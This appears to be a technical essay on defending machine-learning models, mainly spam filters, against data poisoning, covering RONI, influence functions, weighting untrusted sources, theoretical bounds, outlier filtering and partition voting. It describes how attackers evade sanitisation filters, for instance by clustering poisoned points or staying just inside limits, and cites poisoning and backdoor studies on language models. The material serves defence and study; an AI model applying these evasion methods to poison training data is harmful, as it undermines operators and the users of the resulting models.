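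An operator who can guess which mail an attacker will target could add similar messages to the quiz set. But the attacker can run a similar test. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents StingRay, a targeted attack that estimates how much each poisoned example would harm the victim's overall performance and drops those that would harm it too much. The remaining examples got past three defences, including one the researchers had adapted to targeted attacks. Read access is useful here too, because the attacker needs training data similar to the victim's to make this estimate.

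### A genuine message that fails the test

RONI can also throw out a message because it is the first of its kind. Suppose one of the training sets holds 50 spam and 50 legitimate messages. Two of the spam messages advertise cheap drugs and contain the words "pharmacy", "prescription", "refill" and "dosage", which appear nowhere else in the set. Each word has a score of 0.83. A drug advertisement in the quiz set contains all four words and otherwise only neutral ones. Its message score is 0.96, so the filter correctly labels it spam.

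The candidate is a real reminder from the user's pharmacy, with the same four words. Once the filter has learned it as legitimate, each word's score falls to 0.63 and the advertisement's message score falls to 0.72, which the filter labels unsure. If each quiz set has four such advertisements, the filter gets four fewer spam messages right in each set. If the calibration messages changed this count by a median of zero, with a standard deviation of one, the limit is a loss of three, so the operator discards the reminder.

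Learning from the reminder would also have done some good. If the filter doesn't learn from it, the next reminder also scores 0.96 and goes to the spam folder. Learning from it lowers that score to 0.72, which puts the next reminder among the unsure messages, where the user is more likely to find it. But the quiz set contains no pharmacy reminders, so the test doesn't measure this benefit. Later reminders will fail the test in the same way as long as the operator tests each one alone against the same trusted mail.

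Nelson points out a similar problem with new kinds of spam. If a user correctly labels a new scam that resembles business mail, RONI may reject the message because training on it makes some business mail look suspicious. The filter will then be slower to learn about the scam.

### The trusted mail

The test works only if the mail it starts from is clean. A word that appears in one of 50 legitimate messages and none of 50 spam messages has a score of 0.25, and the first dictionary message raises it to 0.50. If ten dictionary messages are already in the training set, an eleventh raises the score only from 0.86 to 0.87. The eleventh message looks almost harmless because the first ten have already done the damage.

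Mail that users have marked as legitimate can still contain an attacker's messages. Nelson also tried an attack in which the spammer sends harmless-looking messages with the same headers he will later use for spam, and the user lets the filter learn them as legitimate. When these messages made up 1% of the training data, more than 80% of the spammer's later messages were not labeled spam, compared with about 10% before the attack. An operator who knows when an intruder arrived is in a better position, because he can use mail from before that date as the trusted set.

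However, an operator with 1,000 trusted messages could instead train on those alone and discard everything suspect. In Nelson's experiment, the trusted and suspect messages came from the same collection in about equal numbers, so a filter trained only on the trusted ones should have done about as well as one trained on clean suspect mail, though he didn't report that comparison. Suspect mail is most worth keeping when it contains something the trusted mail lacks, but new kinds of message are also the hardest to assess fairly with RONI.

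### Estimating the harm without retraining

With three pairs, RONI needs at least three extra trainings for each candidate, so testing 1,000 messages takes at least 3,000. Nelson calls the computation substantial, even though SpamBayes can learn a new message just by updating its counts. For a large neural network, even one retraining per example is infeasible.

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from a model that has already learned from it. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the example's loss, which gives the direction and strength of its pull on the model's parameters. Write H for the Hessian, a matrix that describes how strongly the training set as a whole resists a change in each direction. If the operator removes example i, the parameters change by approximately

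H⁻¹gᵢ

Multiplying this by v, the gradient of the loss on a validation set, gives the approximate change in validation loss:

v · H⁻¹gᵢ

If the result is negative, the model would do better without the example. The operator needs to invert H only once for the whole dataset, and can estimate the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the effects of removing each one.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, show that these estimates are often too small when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. The formula treats H as fixed, although removing an example also removes its contribution to H, which makes the model easier to shift. For logistic regression and similar models, they correct this by dividing the estimate by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage, a measure of how much the fit in its direction depends on that example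 alone. A leverage of 0.1 increases the estimate by 11%, and one of 0.8 multiplies it by five. The uncorrected formula is therefore least accurate for unusual examples, which could be poison or the only genuine messages of their kind.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared both estimates with actual retraining on five datasets, including one of 4,137 emails described by 3,294 word features. The corrected estimates were much closer to the retraining results. The uncorrected estimates tend to be too small by a similar factor throughout, so they are often good enough for ranking examples, though on one set of images even the ranking was wrong. They tested only logistic regression, and they do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

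The results on language models so far are useful but incomplete. *f-INE* (2025) describes a test on a set of example instructions, including some the researchers had planted that made a model more negative about Joe Biden. Their method ranked just over 60% of the planted instructions among the most influential 20% of examples, compared with 44% for an older method, LESS. Discarding that 20% would have left nearly 40% of the planted instructions in the set. The ranking also relied on test questions about Biden, so an operator would have had to know the attack's subject, just as RONI needs quiz messages that resemble the target of a focused attack.

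A high influence score doesn't prove that an example is harmful, so some researchers use influence only to narrow the search. The defence in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), designed for models that summarise text, averages each example's influence over 1,000 clean documents. It then examines the meaning of the top 20% to decide which are poisoned. Like RONI, it needs trusted data to begin with.

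Retraining is still the way to check whether discarding data helped. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, removed the 30 training examples that each method rated most unsafe and retrained the model. In one setting, removing the examples LESS chose improved safety more than removing those chosen by methods that do not measure influence. Tests like this usually rely on planted examples because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, nobody knows the right answer for real training data.

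Influence scores can also guide training without deleting any data. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) proposes penalising, during training, the examples that most encourage toxic output, on the grounds that filtering them out has generally worked less well than other measures.

Different kinds of attribution can also give different results about which data shaped a model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. For example, a supplier who wanted to keep a suspect dataset in use could report only the result that made it look harmless.

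## A dataset in which one source is suspect

Sometimes an operator knows only that an intruder has had access to one supplier's data. Suppose a firm trains its spam filter on mail that its own staff labelled, which it trusts, and on a larger collection from a supplier that has just reported a break-in. The firm doesn't know which of the supplier's messages the intruder added or relabelled, or how many. It can drop the whole collection, pool it with its own mail, or look for something in between.

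### When pooling pays

A simple model illustrates what the choice depends on. It follows the general form of results from learning theory but omits their constants. Let m be the number of trusted examples, s the number of suspect ones, and d the complexity of the family of models the learner chooses from. Theorists usually measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier, this is roughly the number of features.

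Error here means how much more often the trained model is wrong than the best model in the family. With n clean examples it is about √(d/n), so the trusted data alone give

√(d/m)

If the attacker has corrupted a share c of the suspect source, pooling gives

√(d/(m + s)) + cs/(m + s)

The second term is the contamination fraction of the pool, meaning the share of it that the attacker controls.

If d = 100, m = 10,000 and s = 90,000, the trusted data alone give an error of 10%. Pooling cuts the first term to 3.2%, so it gives a lower total error only if less than 6.8% of the pool is corrupt. Since the suspect source makes up nine tenths of the pool, less than about 7.6% of that source can be corrupt. If the firm has 100 times as much of both kinds of data, the trusted data alone give an error of 1%, and the limit for the suspect source falls to about 0.76%.

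| Corrupt share of the suspect source | Pooled error, smaller firm (10% without the source) | Pooled error, larger firm (1% without the source) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 9.3% |

Adding a source that is 2% corrupt halves the smaller firm's error and doubles the larger firm's. Suspect data help by reducing the error that comes from having too few examples, and a learner with plenty of trusted data has little such error. The harm depends on the attacker's share of the pool, so enlarging the pool does not reduce it if that share stays the same. A learner with more trusted data should therefore discard a suspect source at a lower level of corruption.

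Setting the two errors equal gives the break-even point for any amounts of data:

c = √(d/m) × u/(u + 1), where u = √((m + s)/m)

The factor u/(u + 1) is close to one half when the suspect source is very small and approaches one as the source grows. The break-even point therefore lies between half the trusted-only error and the full trusted-only error, however much suspect data the supplier offers.

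The firm will seldom know c. But the pooled error rises linearly with c, so a firm that cares about the average error needs only the expected value of c. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the intruder changed nothing and a 10% chance that half the collection is corrupt. The expected corrupt share is 5%, and pooling gives an average error of 7.7%, compared with 10% for dropping the source. But if half the collection is corrupt, the error from pooling is 48%. A firm that couldn't tolerate that would drop the source, even though pooling is better on average.

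### A limit that more data cannot lift

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a paper from 1993, showed that no cleverer way of learning from the pool can make the contamination term go away. In their setting, each example has the same independent chance a of coming from the attacker, who knows the correct rule and the state of the learner and has unlimited computing power. A learner that must guarantee an error below e, whatever the distribution of the data, can do so only if

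a < e/(1 + e)

For an error of 10%, the contamination fraction must be below 1/11, or 9.1%. The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the learner but require different answers. In a spam filter, they could be these:

- In the first, invoices are legitimate and newsletters are spam. The learner receives 1,000 genuine examples of legitimate mail, of which 900 are personal letters and 100 are invoices. The attacker adds 100 newsletters labelled legitimate.
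- In the second, newsletters are legitimate and invoices are spam. The learner receives 900 letters and 100 newsletters, and the attacker adds 100 invoices labelled legitimate.

Either way, the learner has 900 letters, 100 invoices and 100 newsletters, all labelled legitimate. The attacker can balance the spam examples in the same way, so the learner has to guess. A wrong guess sends 10% of the legitimate mail to the spam folder. Eleven million examples in the same proportions would be just as ambiguous as 1,100.

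The bound implies that a learner with contamination fraction a cannot guarantee an error below a/(1 − a). At the smaller firm's break-even point, the pool is 6.8% corrupt and this floor is 7.3%, so the illustration, if anything, slightly overstates the case for pooling. But the floor assumes the worst case, and an intruder who doesn't know exactly what is ambiguous to the learner will do less damage.

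Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can reach error e if the contamination fraction is below e/4. It has to find the model that disagrees with the fewest training examples, and that search can take impractically long. Getting close to the upper limit also takes far more data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner needs on the order of

e/Δ² + d/Δ

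examples, where Δ is the gap between the limit and the actual contamination fraction. For e = 10% and d = 100, this comes to about 11,000 examples if the gap is one percentage point and about 200,000 if it is a tenth of a point.

### An attacker with one message in mind

An attacker who wants the filter to misjudge one particular message, such as the rival's bid in Nelson's example, can succeed by poisoning much less data than one who wants to raise the overall error. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies an attacker who knows which input the model will face and may change a limited number of training examples to make it fail on that input. The paper assumes that some model in the family is always right. If the attacker's share of the training set shrinks towards zero as the set grows, a suitable learner's error also goes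 to zero. If the share stays constant, the attacker can in some cases push the expected error towards 100%.

The positive result builds on a voting method by Levine and Feizi. The learner splits the training set into blocks, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each example the attacker adds goes into one block, so it can change only one vote. Suppose the attacker controls 1,000 of a million examples and the learner makes about 31,600 blocks of 32. The attacker can then change at most 3.2% of the votes. If the set grows to 100 million examples, of which the attacker controls 10,000, the learner can make a million blocks of 100. Each model then has three times as much data, and the attacker can change at most 1% of the votes. The operator can also use the margin of the vote to calculate how many examples an attacker would have to change to reverse a given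 prediction.

An attack that needs only a fixed number of documents takes up a shrinking share of the training set as the set grows, so the theorem covers it. But the theorem's guarantee holds only for a learner designed to resist such attacks, not for ordinary training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the models that were most accurate without an attack, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable to targeted attacks, and regularisation didn't help.

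*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who controls a constant share of the training data, and measures error as the proportion of inputs that the attacker could successfully target. When a perfect model exists, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is proportional to d × a. An attacker who knows the target can therefore do up to d times as much harm as one who doesn't.

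There is rarely a perfect model for real mail. For the case where there isn't one, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) found in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the best achievable excess error is about √(d × a), up to logarithmic factors. The learner has to make some random choices to achieve this, but the guarantee holds even if the attacker can see them.

This changes the firm's calculation drastically. If √(d × a) replaces the contamination term in the illustration, the pooled error becomes

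√(d/(m + s)) × (1 + √j)

where j is the number of corrupt examples. For the smaller firm, this reaches the trusted-only error of 10% when j is about 5, out of 90,000 suspect messages. The larger firm's limit is also about 5, out of nine million, because only the ratio of suspect to trusted data matters. The constants missing from the formula could easily turn 5 into 1 or 50. But a firm that fears a targeted attack should ask how many messages the intruder could have planted, since a small percentage of a large collection is still far too many.

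### Giving a source less weight

These limits apply to a learner that does not distinguish between the sources of its training data. The firm knows which messages came from the supplier, and it can use that knowledge without discarding them all. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) weights each source by how well it agrees with a small trusted reference set.

They measure agreement by the discrepancy, the largest difference that any model in the family shows between its error on the source and its error on the reference set. To estimate it, the operator flips the labels in one of the two datasets and trains a model on both together. A model that fits this mixture well does well on one of the original datasets and badly on the other. If Dᵢ is the discrepancy of source i and mᵢ its number of examples, the operator chooses weights wᵢ that add up to one and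 minimise

Σ wᵢDᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the second favours spreading the weight over as many examples as possible. If the reference set is one of the sources, a very large λ amounts to pooling all the data, and λ = 0 amounts to using only the trusted data. The operator picks λ by testing on the reference set.

The method assumes that the reference set comes from the distribution the model will face, and that each source supplies independent draws from its own distribution. Any number of sources can be bad. With high probability, the excess error is at most twice the weighted average discrepancy, plus terms that shrink as the amount of data grows.

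In the illustration, a suspect source with a corrupt share c has a discrepancy of at most c. When c is 7.6%, the smaller firm has an error of 10% whether it drops the source or pools it. Giving the source a weight of about 59%, instead of the 90% it has in the pool, lowers the error to 9.0%. A firm should give the source some weight until c reaches the firm's error from trusted data alone, which is 10% for the smaller firm and 1% for the larger. Weighting therefore only slightly raises the corrupt share at which a firm should discard the whole source, and that share is still lower for a firm with more trusted data.

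Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products, training classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Each product in turn supplied 100 trusted reviews, and each of the others supplied 100 more. The average error was 30.1% with the trusted reviews alone, 31.2% with all of the roughly 95,700 reviews pooled, and 28.9% with the pooled reviews weighted. Nobody had tampered with the reviews. Pooling them increased the error because the other products were different.

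In a second set of experiments, they divided animal photographs into 60 groups of 500, trusted one group, and corrupted some of the others, for instance by shuffling labels or blurring images. With 50 of the 59 untrusted groups corrupted, weighting the groups did significantly better than using the trusted group alone in 442 of 510 comparisons and never significantly worse. With all 59 corrupted, the two methods did equally well throughout. However, none of these corruptions came from an attacker trying to evade the weighting.

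Such an attacker can corrupt some of the data undetected. A reference set of m examples can measure a discrepancy only to within about √(d/m), because even two clean samples differ by chance. For the smaller firm this margin is 10%, about the level of corruption at which the source becomes worthless. A targeted attack with five messages would not visibly change the discrepancy.

### A clean majority of sources

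A firm with several data suppliers may not need a trusted set. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) assume that N sources each supply m examples, that more than half of the sources are clean, and that the clean ones all draw from the same distribution. The attacker knows all the data and the learning algorithm, and can completely rewrite the data from the other sources.

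The learner computes the discrepancy between every pair of sources, keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others, and trains on the sources it kept. The clean sources are close to one another, so it keeps them all. Because fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, any source it keeps must be close to at least one clean source, so training on it can't do much harm. The learner doesn't need to know how many sources are corrupt, and if none are, it does about as well as it would by pooling all the data.

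If k sources are clean and a share b is corrupt, the excess error is at most on the order of

1/√(km) + b/√m

Both terms go to zero as the sources grow, so this learner avoids the error floor that Kearns and Li found for a single dataset. Suppose ten suppliers, two of them corrupt, replace the smaller firm's trusted mail with 10,000 messages each. Scaling both terms by √d, as in the illustration, gives an error of about 5.5%, whereas training on one clean supplier's messages alone would give 10%. An honest supplier therefore gains from sharing data even when some of the others are malicious.

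The learner can get its error below the floor only because it knows which source each example came from. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that if it merges the sources first, an attacker can, for some distributions, keep the error above b/(8(1 − b)) with a probability of more than 5%, however large the sources are. With two corrupt suppliers out of ten, that bound is about 3%. The error can also stay above b/(8m) however many suppliers of the same size are added, because a corrupt source with few examples can look like a clean one that happened to draw unusual examples.

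The assumption that all clean sources share one distribution is strong. If nine suppliers collect English mail and the tenth collects Welsh mail, the tenth's data may differ so much from the rest that the learner drops it as if it were corrupt. An attacker who can easily register as several new suppliers can also turn the clean majority into a minority.

### Mostly corrupt data and a few trusted points

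When most of the data are corrupt, no method can be sure of finding the single right answer from those data alone, because an attacker can invent a second group of examples that looks just as plausible as the genuine one. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) instead asks the learner for a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. The learner can then use a few trusted points to choose among them.

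Their clearest result is about estimating the mean of points in d dimensions. A share g of the points is genuine, drawn independently from a distribution with a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and the rest can be anything. With at least about d/g points, the learner can produce a list whose length is proportional to 1/g, and with high probability one entry is within about

σ√(log(2/g)/g)

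of the true mean, up to a constant.

To find these candidates, the algorithm first gives every data point its own estimate of the mean and keeps the estimates close together. Corrupt points can affect the other estimates only by distorting the region that contains them all, and the algorithm removes points that distort it noticeably as outliers. It then groups the remaining estimates into clusters and returns one candidate per cluster. The number of trusted points needed to choose among the candidates grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. For some other learning problems, a single trusted point can be enough.

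If 20% of the data are genuine, the formula gives an error of 3.4σ. In 10,000 dimensions, a single genuine point is typically 100σ from the mean, and the average of 100 trusted points is still 10σ away. A firm with 100 trusted points would therefore get a more accurate estimate by using the suspect dataset, even though four fifths of it is corrupt. The average of about 870 trusted points is just as accurate, and with more than that the suspect data add nothing. The constant in the bound would change this threshold, but here too a learner with more trusted data has less reason to keep the suspect data.

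The guarantee is much weaker for classification. Charikar and colleagues note that for a standard linear classifier, their bound on the loss is essentially no better than the loss of a model that always gives both labels equal probability. The result therefore guarantees little about the firm's spam filter.

Even where the method works, the error doesn't fall to zero as the suspect dataset grows. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that earlier algorithms could only produce lists of low accuracy, so a learner that used trusted points to choose from one had a large error. It describes the best way to combine a little trusted data with a lot of suspect data as an open question.

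### An attacker who chooses what to corrupt

In Kearns and Li's setting, chance decides which examples the attacker gets to replace. This suits a spammer whose messages arrive among everyone else's. An intruder who can edit a supplier's files is more dangerous, because they can choose to remove the examples that would have shown the learner the right answer. Suppose a collection of 1,000 legitimate messages contains 800 letters and 200 invoices, and the intruder replaces 100 of the invoices with newsletters. If the collection had instead contained 800 letters and 200 newsletters, replacing 100 of the newsletters with invoices would have produced the same result. The learner therefore cannot tell whether invoices or newsletters are the legitimate kind, so changing 10% of the messages has left it unsure about 20% of the legitimate mail.

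Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2002 proof by Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz that this floor of 2a holds in general. Doubling the contamination term in the illustration lowers the smaller firm's break-even point from 7.6% to 3.8%.

The same applies to whole sources. The bound of 5.5% for ten suppliers assumes the corrupt ones were chosen before anyone saw the data. If the attacker can inspect all ten collections and then pick two to corrupt, b/√m in the bound becomes b^(1/4)/√m, and the figure rises to about 10.2%, slightly worse than using only one clean supplier. The attacker biases the remaining data by picking the suppliers whose data would have corrected the others. Learning still succeeds as the sources grow, and Konstantinov and colleagues believe the fourth root reflects their method of proof more than a real loss of accuracy.

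The guarantee fails completely if the attacker can reach a few examples in every source. Suppose an attacker controls 10% of all the data, which comes from ten suppliers. If those examples all come from one supplier, the other nine are clean and the learner's error can go to zero. If they are spread evenly over all ten, none is clean and the error floor of at least 11% returns. An operator therefore needs to know, before relying on a clean majority, whether the suppliers share anything an attacker could use to reach them all, such as a cloud provider.

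The guarantee for Konstantinov and Lampert's weights holds whichever sources are bad, as long as the reference set is clean, but it doesn't cover an attacker who edits individual examples after seeing them. In Charikar and colleagues' analysis, letting the attacker choose which points to replace worsens the error bounds by a factor of at most 1/√g, where g is the fraction of the data that is genuine. When g is 20%, that factor is about 2.2.

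Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared attacks in which chance picks the examples to be corrupted with attacks in which the attacker picks them, for learners that must finish in a practical amount of time. They found the two essentially equivalent when the learner has to cope with any distribution. The gap can be much larger when the learner is designed for one known distribution. Assuming that standard cryptography is sound, for any ratio, even 1,000 to 1, there are problems in which an efficient learner of this kind can tolerate that many times more corruption when chance picks the examples than when the attacker does.

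The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictions. Adding the same message to their training data twice, once labelled spam and once legitimate, doesn't affect what they learn. Some other learners tolerate more randomly placed corruption because they use contradictions as evidence. If a message's correct label never varies, at least one message in each contradictory pair must have come from the attacker, and a learner that ignores the pair loses that information.

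## Removing outliers when the attacker knows the filter

An operator who doesn't want to lose a whole source can look for bad examples one at a time. Reject On Negative Impact does this by retraining, which is slow. A faster method is to remove outliers, the examples that look least like the rest of their class, and train on what is left. This assumes that a poisoned example close to the genuine ones would barely change the model, so the attacker has to put it somewhere unusual. But an attacker who knows the filter can plan around it, and how well this works depends on which data the operator used to decide what is normal.

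### Trusted centres and poisoned centres

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a learner that filters its data and then fits a two-class linear classifier. The attacker knows the algorithm, has read all the clean training data, and can add examples but not alter existing ones. The filter applies two rules. The sphere rule removes any example too far from the centre (the average) of its class. The slab rule removes any example too far from its class's centre when distance is measured along the line between the two centres.

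This filter was tried in two versions. One uses the true centres, as if the operator had unlimited trusted data. In the other, the operator computes the centres from the whole training set, including the poison.

For the version with true centres, they worked out a limit on the damage that any attack could do. Let n be the number of clean examples, p the number of poisoned examples per clean one, and A the region that the filter accepts. The argument has four steps:

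1. With enough data, the model's average loss on new examples is about the same as on the clean training examples.
2. No loss is negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned examples can only raise the total.
3. Training picks the model with the smallest total, so that total is no larger than it would be for any other model f.
4. Against a given f, the attacker can do no better than put every poisoned example at the point in A where f has the highest loss.

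For any f, the worst-case loss is therefore at most about

U(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + p × max ℓ(f(x), y), with the maximum over all (x, y) in A

Every f gives a valid limit, so the best limit comes from the f that minimizes U(f). To find this f, the algorithm repeatedly picks the worst poisoned point for the current model and adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The points it collects also form an attack, and if that attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, the limit is tight. The calculation assumes that the filter removes no important clean examples, and it needs clean data to start from, so it is suited to testing a filter in advance rather than checking a dataset after a breach.

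Their loss is at least 1 for every example the classifier gets wrong, so a limit on the average loss also limits the error rate. For a set of handwritten ones and sevens, the limit was 7% even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. For photographs of dogs and fish, it was 10%. No attack they tried pushed the error above 4% on either dataset.

Film reviews were far easier to attack. When the task was to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, adding 3% poisoned data (750 reviews to 25,000) raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The filter already used the true centres, so a better estimate of them would not have prevented this.

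Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of features. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict. As in the previous section's 10,000-dimensional example, a typical clean example can be 100 units from the centre even if each feature varies by only about one unit. A sphere large enough to contain it also contains a poisoned example that deviates by 100 units in a single direction, far more than any genuine example does. The slab rule limits such deviations along only one line.

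When the operator computed the centres from the poisoned data, the image datasets became vulnerable too. With 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the photographs. The attacker piled up examples in one place, which moved the centre of one class and turned the line between the centres. The slab then accepted points far outside the original region. With 5% poison or less, both datasets were still safe.

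This suggests that the operator could compute the centres from a trusted set that is too small to train on, and use them to filter everything else. The average of 100 trusted examples from a class is typically ten times closer to the true centre than a single example is, and an attacker can't move it by adding poison.

### Poisoned points placed close together

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to pass whichever of five filters the operator chose. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of examples in each class.

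| What the filter removes | How the poisoned points pass |
|---|---|
| Points far from the centre of their class | They stay just inside the limit |
| Points far from their centre along the line between the classes | They stay just inside the limit |
| Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | They are one another's neighbours |
| Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Together they pull the model until it fits them |
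| Points outside the few directions that describe most of the data | Together they help determine those directions |

The last three filters fail because they score each point by its resemblance to other points, some of which the attacker wrote. A filter that removes a single strange email because it has no near neighbours will keep six copies of it, because each copy has five neighbours at distance zero. Removing duplicates doesn't help much, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

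Koh and colleagues proved that crowding the points together need not weaken the attack. For two common kinds of linear classifier, and a filter whose accepted region is fixed and convex (without dents or holes), an attacker can do as much damage with copies of just two points, one in each class, as with many scattered points.

With 3% poison, the attacks raised the error on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and on the film reviews from 12% to 29%. They again had little effect on the error for the digits. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters, so an operator who had tried only those would have thought the filters worked.

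The Enron training set had 4,137 emails, so adding 3% means adding 124 poisoned emails. If all 124 pass, a filter that always removes 5% throws out about 213 genuine emails. Some of these will be the only examples of their kind, because the third filter selects messages with no near neighbours. Koh and colleagues also left out an attacker who arranges the poison so that the filter discards particularly useful clean examples, and they acknowledge that this omission favours the defender.

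The attacker had considerable advantages, including access to the clean training data, the learning procedure and even the test examples. The poisoned emails were only lists of word counts, and a person reading them might have noticed that they made no sense. But computation was not an obstacle. One attack took 286 minutes to push the Enron error to 17%, and a newer one took 27 seconds.

### What filtering costs when nobody attacks

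Most operators who filter their data will not be under attack most of the time. In *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020) tested defences for linear regression, which predicts a number such as the price of a house. They compared several learners that drop suspicious examples or give them less weight. On unpoisoned data, all of these learners predicted about as well as one with no defence.

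Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that this may be because the datasets were highly redundant, so the remaining examples were enough. They did not test data with little redundancy. A textbook formula gives some idea of what to expect. If a learner fits d independent, bell-shaped features to n examples by ordinary least squares, its expected squared error on new examples is

noise × (n − 1)/(n − d − 1)

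The study's dataset on electrical grid stability had 12 features and 840 training examples. By this formula, losing half of the examples at random raises the error by 1.5%. The house-price dataset also had 840 examples but 274 features, and the same loss would nearly double the error. Real features of houses overlap a good deal, and the learners in the study used regularisation, which probably explains why the defences raised the error so little even on these data. An operator whose features were independent could not count on so small an increase.

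The formula also assumes that the lost examples are a random selection, but a filter removes the extreme ones, which are often the most informative. For instance, very small and very large houses help most in estimating how the price of a house rises with its size. If a feature follows a bell curve, the 5% of examples furthest from the average provide about 28% of the information about the slope. Removing them widens the margin of error by 18%, compared with less than 3% for a random 5%.

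Old methods for dealing with outliers can also do harm during an attack. Weerasinghe and colleagues tested two, Huber regression and RANSAC, on poisoned house-price data. The average squared error was up to 100% higher with Huber regression than with no defence, and up to 62% higher with RANSAC. Both methods are meant for random errors, and in data with many features a carefully placed example may not stand out.

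### Training many models and taking a vote

An operator can keep every example and limit how much each one influences the model, instead of deciding which examples are bad. Regularisation is the obvious way to do this, but Koh and colleagues found that more of it can make a learner easier to poison. This is probably because, under the loss they used, an example stops influencing the model once the model fits it well enough. A heavily regularised model may never fit the poisoned examples that well, so they continue to influence it.

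The voting method from the previous section, in which each model learns from its own part of the training set, gives a firm guarantee. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assign each example to a part by a fixed formula that uses only the example's content, so inserting an example doesn't move the others.

At worst, an inserted example switches one model's vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winning answer leads by 300 votes, an attacker who inserts fewer than 150 examples can't overturn that lead. Altering an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, possibly in different parts, so it can switch two models' votes. Fewer than 75 alterations therefore can't overturn the same lead.

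The operator can use the same calculation to compare keeping suspect data with discarding it. If an intruder added at most 100 examples, deleting them all and retraining would not change the answer on any input where the vote leads by 300, so the operator gains nothing on those inputs by discarding the examples. If the operator deletes them anyway, only the models trained on them need retraining.

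The price is that every model sees very little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs:

| Dataset | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
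| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | None |

For digits, 50 examples are enough to train a model that is usually right, and the vote corrects most of the remaining errors. Photographs are harder to learn. With 50 models, each trains on only 2% of the data, and the vote classifies 70% of the test images correctly, but it comes with a guarantee against nine insertions. A single modern network trained on the whole set classifies about 92% correctly. Splitting the data further also weakens the guarantee, because weak models disagree and the winning class's lead in the vote shrinks.

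The results are much better if the attacker could change only labels. Each model can then learn what photographs look like from all 50,000 training images and take labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate, and for half of the test images it withstood 392 changed labels. An operator who can show that the attacker had no access to the images has a good reason to keep them.

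*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method by training several models on each example, assigning examples to models so as to allow a stronger guarantee. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, in which the attacker trains the model to misjudge any input that carries a certain pattern. This protection holds as long as the pattern wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

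There may not be much room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that a learner needing n examples to predict accurately can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. Nobody had proved this in general, but if it is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models need as few examples as any learner could. The results for digits fit the conjecture. With 50 examples per model, N/n is 1,200, and the typical image withstood 448 changes. A learner that needs fewer examples can therefore tolerate more poison, which is another reason trusted data are valuable even when there are too few to train on alone.

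### Training against simulated attacks

Adversarial training, originally a defence against evasion, adds deliberately misleading inputs with correct labels to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to poisoning. At each training step, the learner randomly splits a small batch of images into two groups. It treats one group as the targets of an imaginary attacker and slightly alters the other to make the model misclassify the targets. It then trains on both groups with their original labels. The operator doesn't have to identify any real poison or have any trusted data.

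In one test, the attacker made small changes to 1% of the CIFAR-10 images so that the model would misclassify one chosen image. The learner retrained only the last layer of an existing network. The attack worked in all 20 trials against an undefended model and in two of 20 after adversarial training, which reduced accuracy from 92% to 88.6% and increased training time from eight minutes to 40. Differential privacy stopped only three of 20 attacks, even with enough noise to reduce accuracy to 70%.

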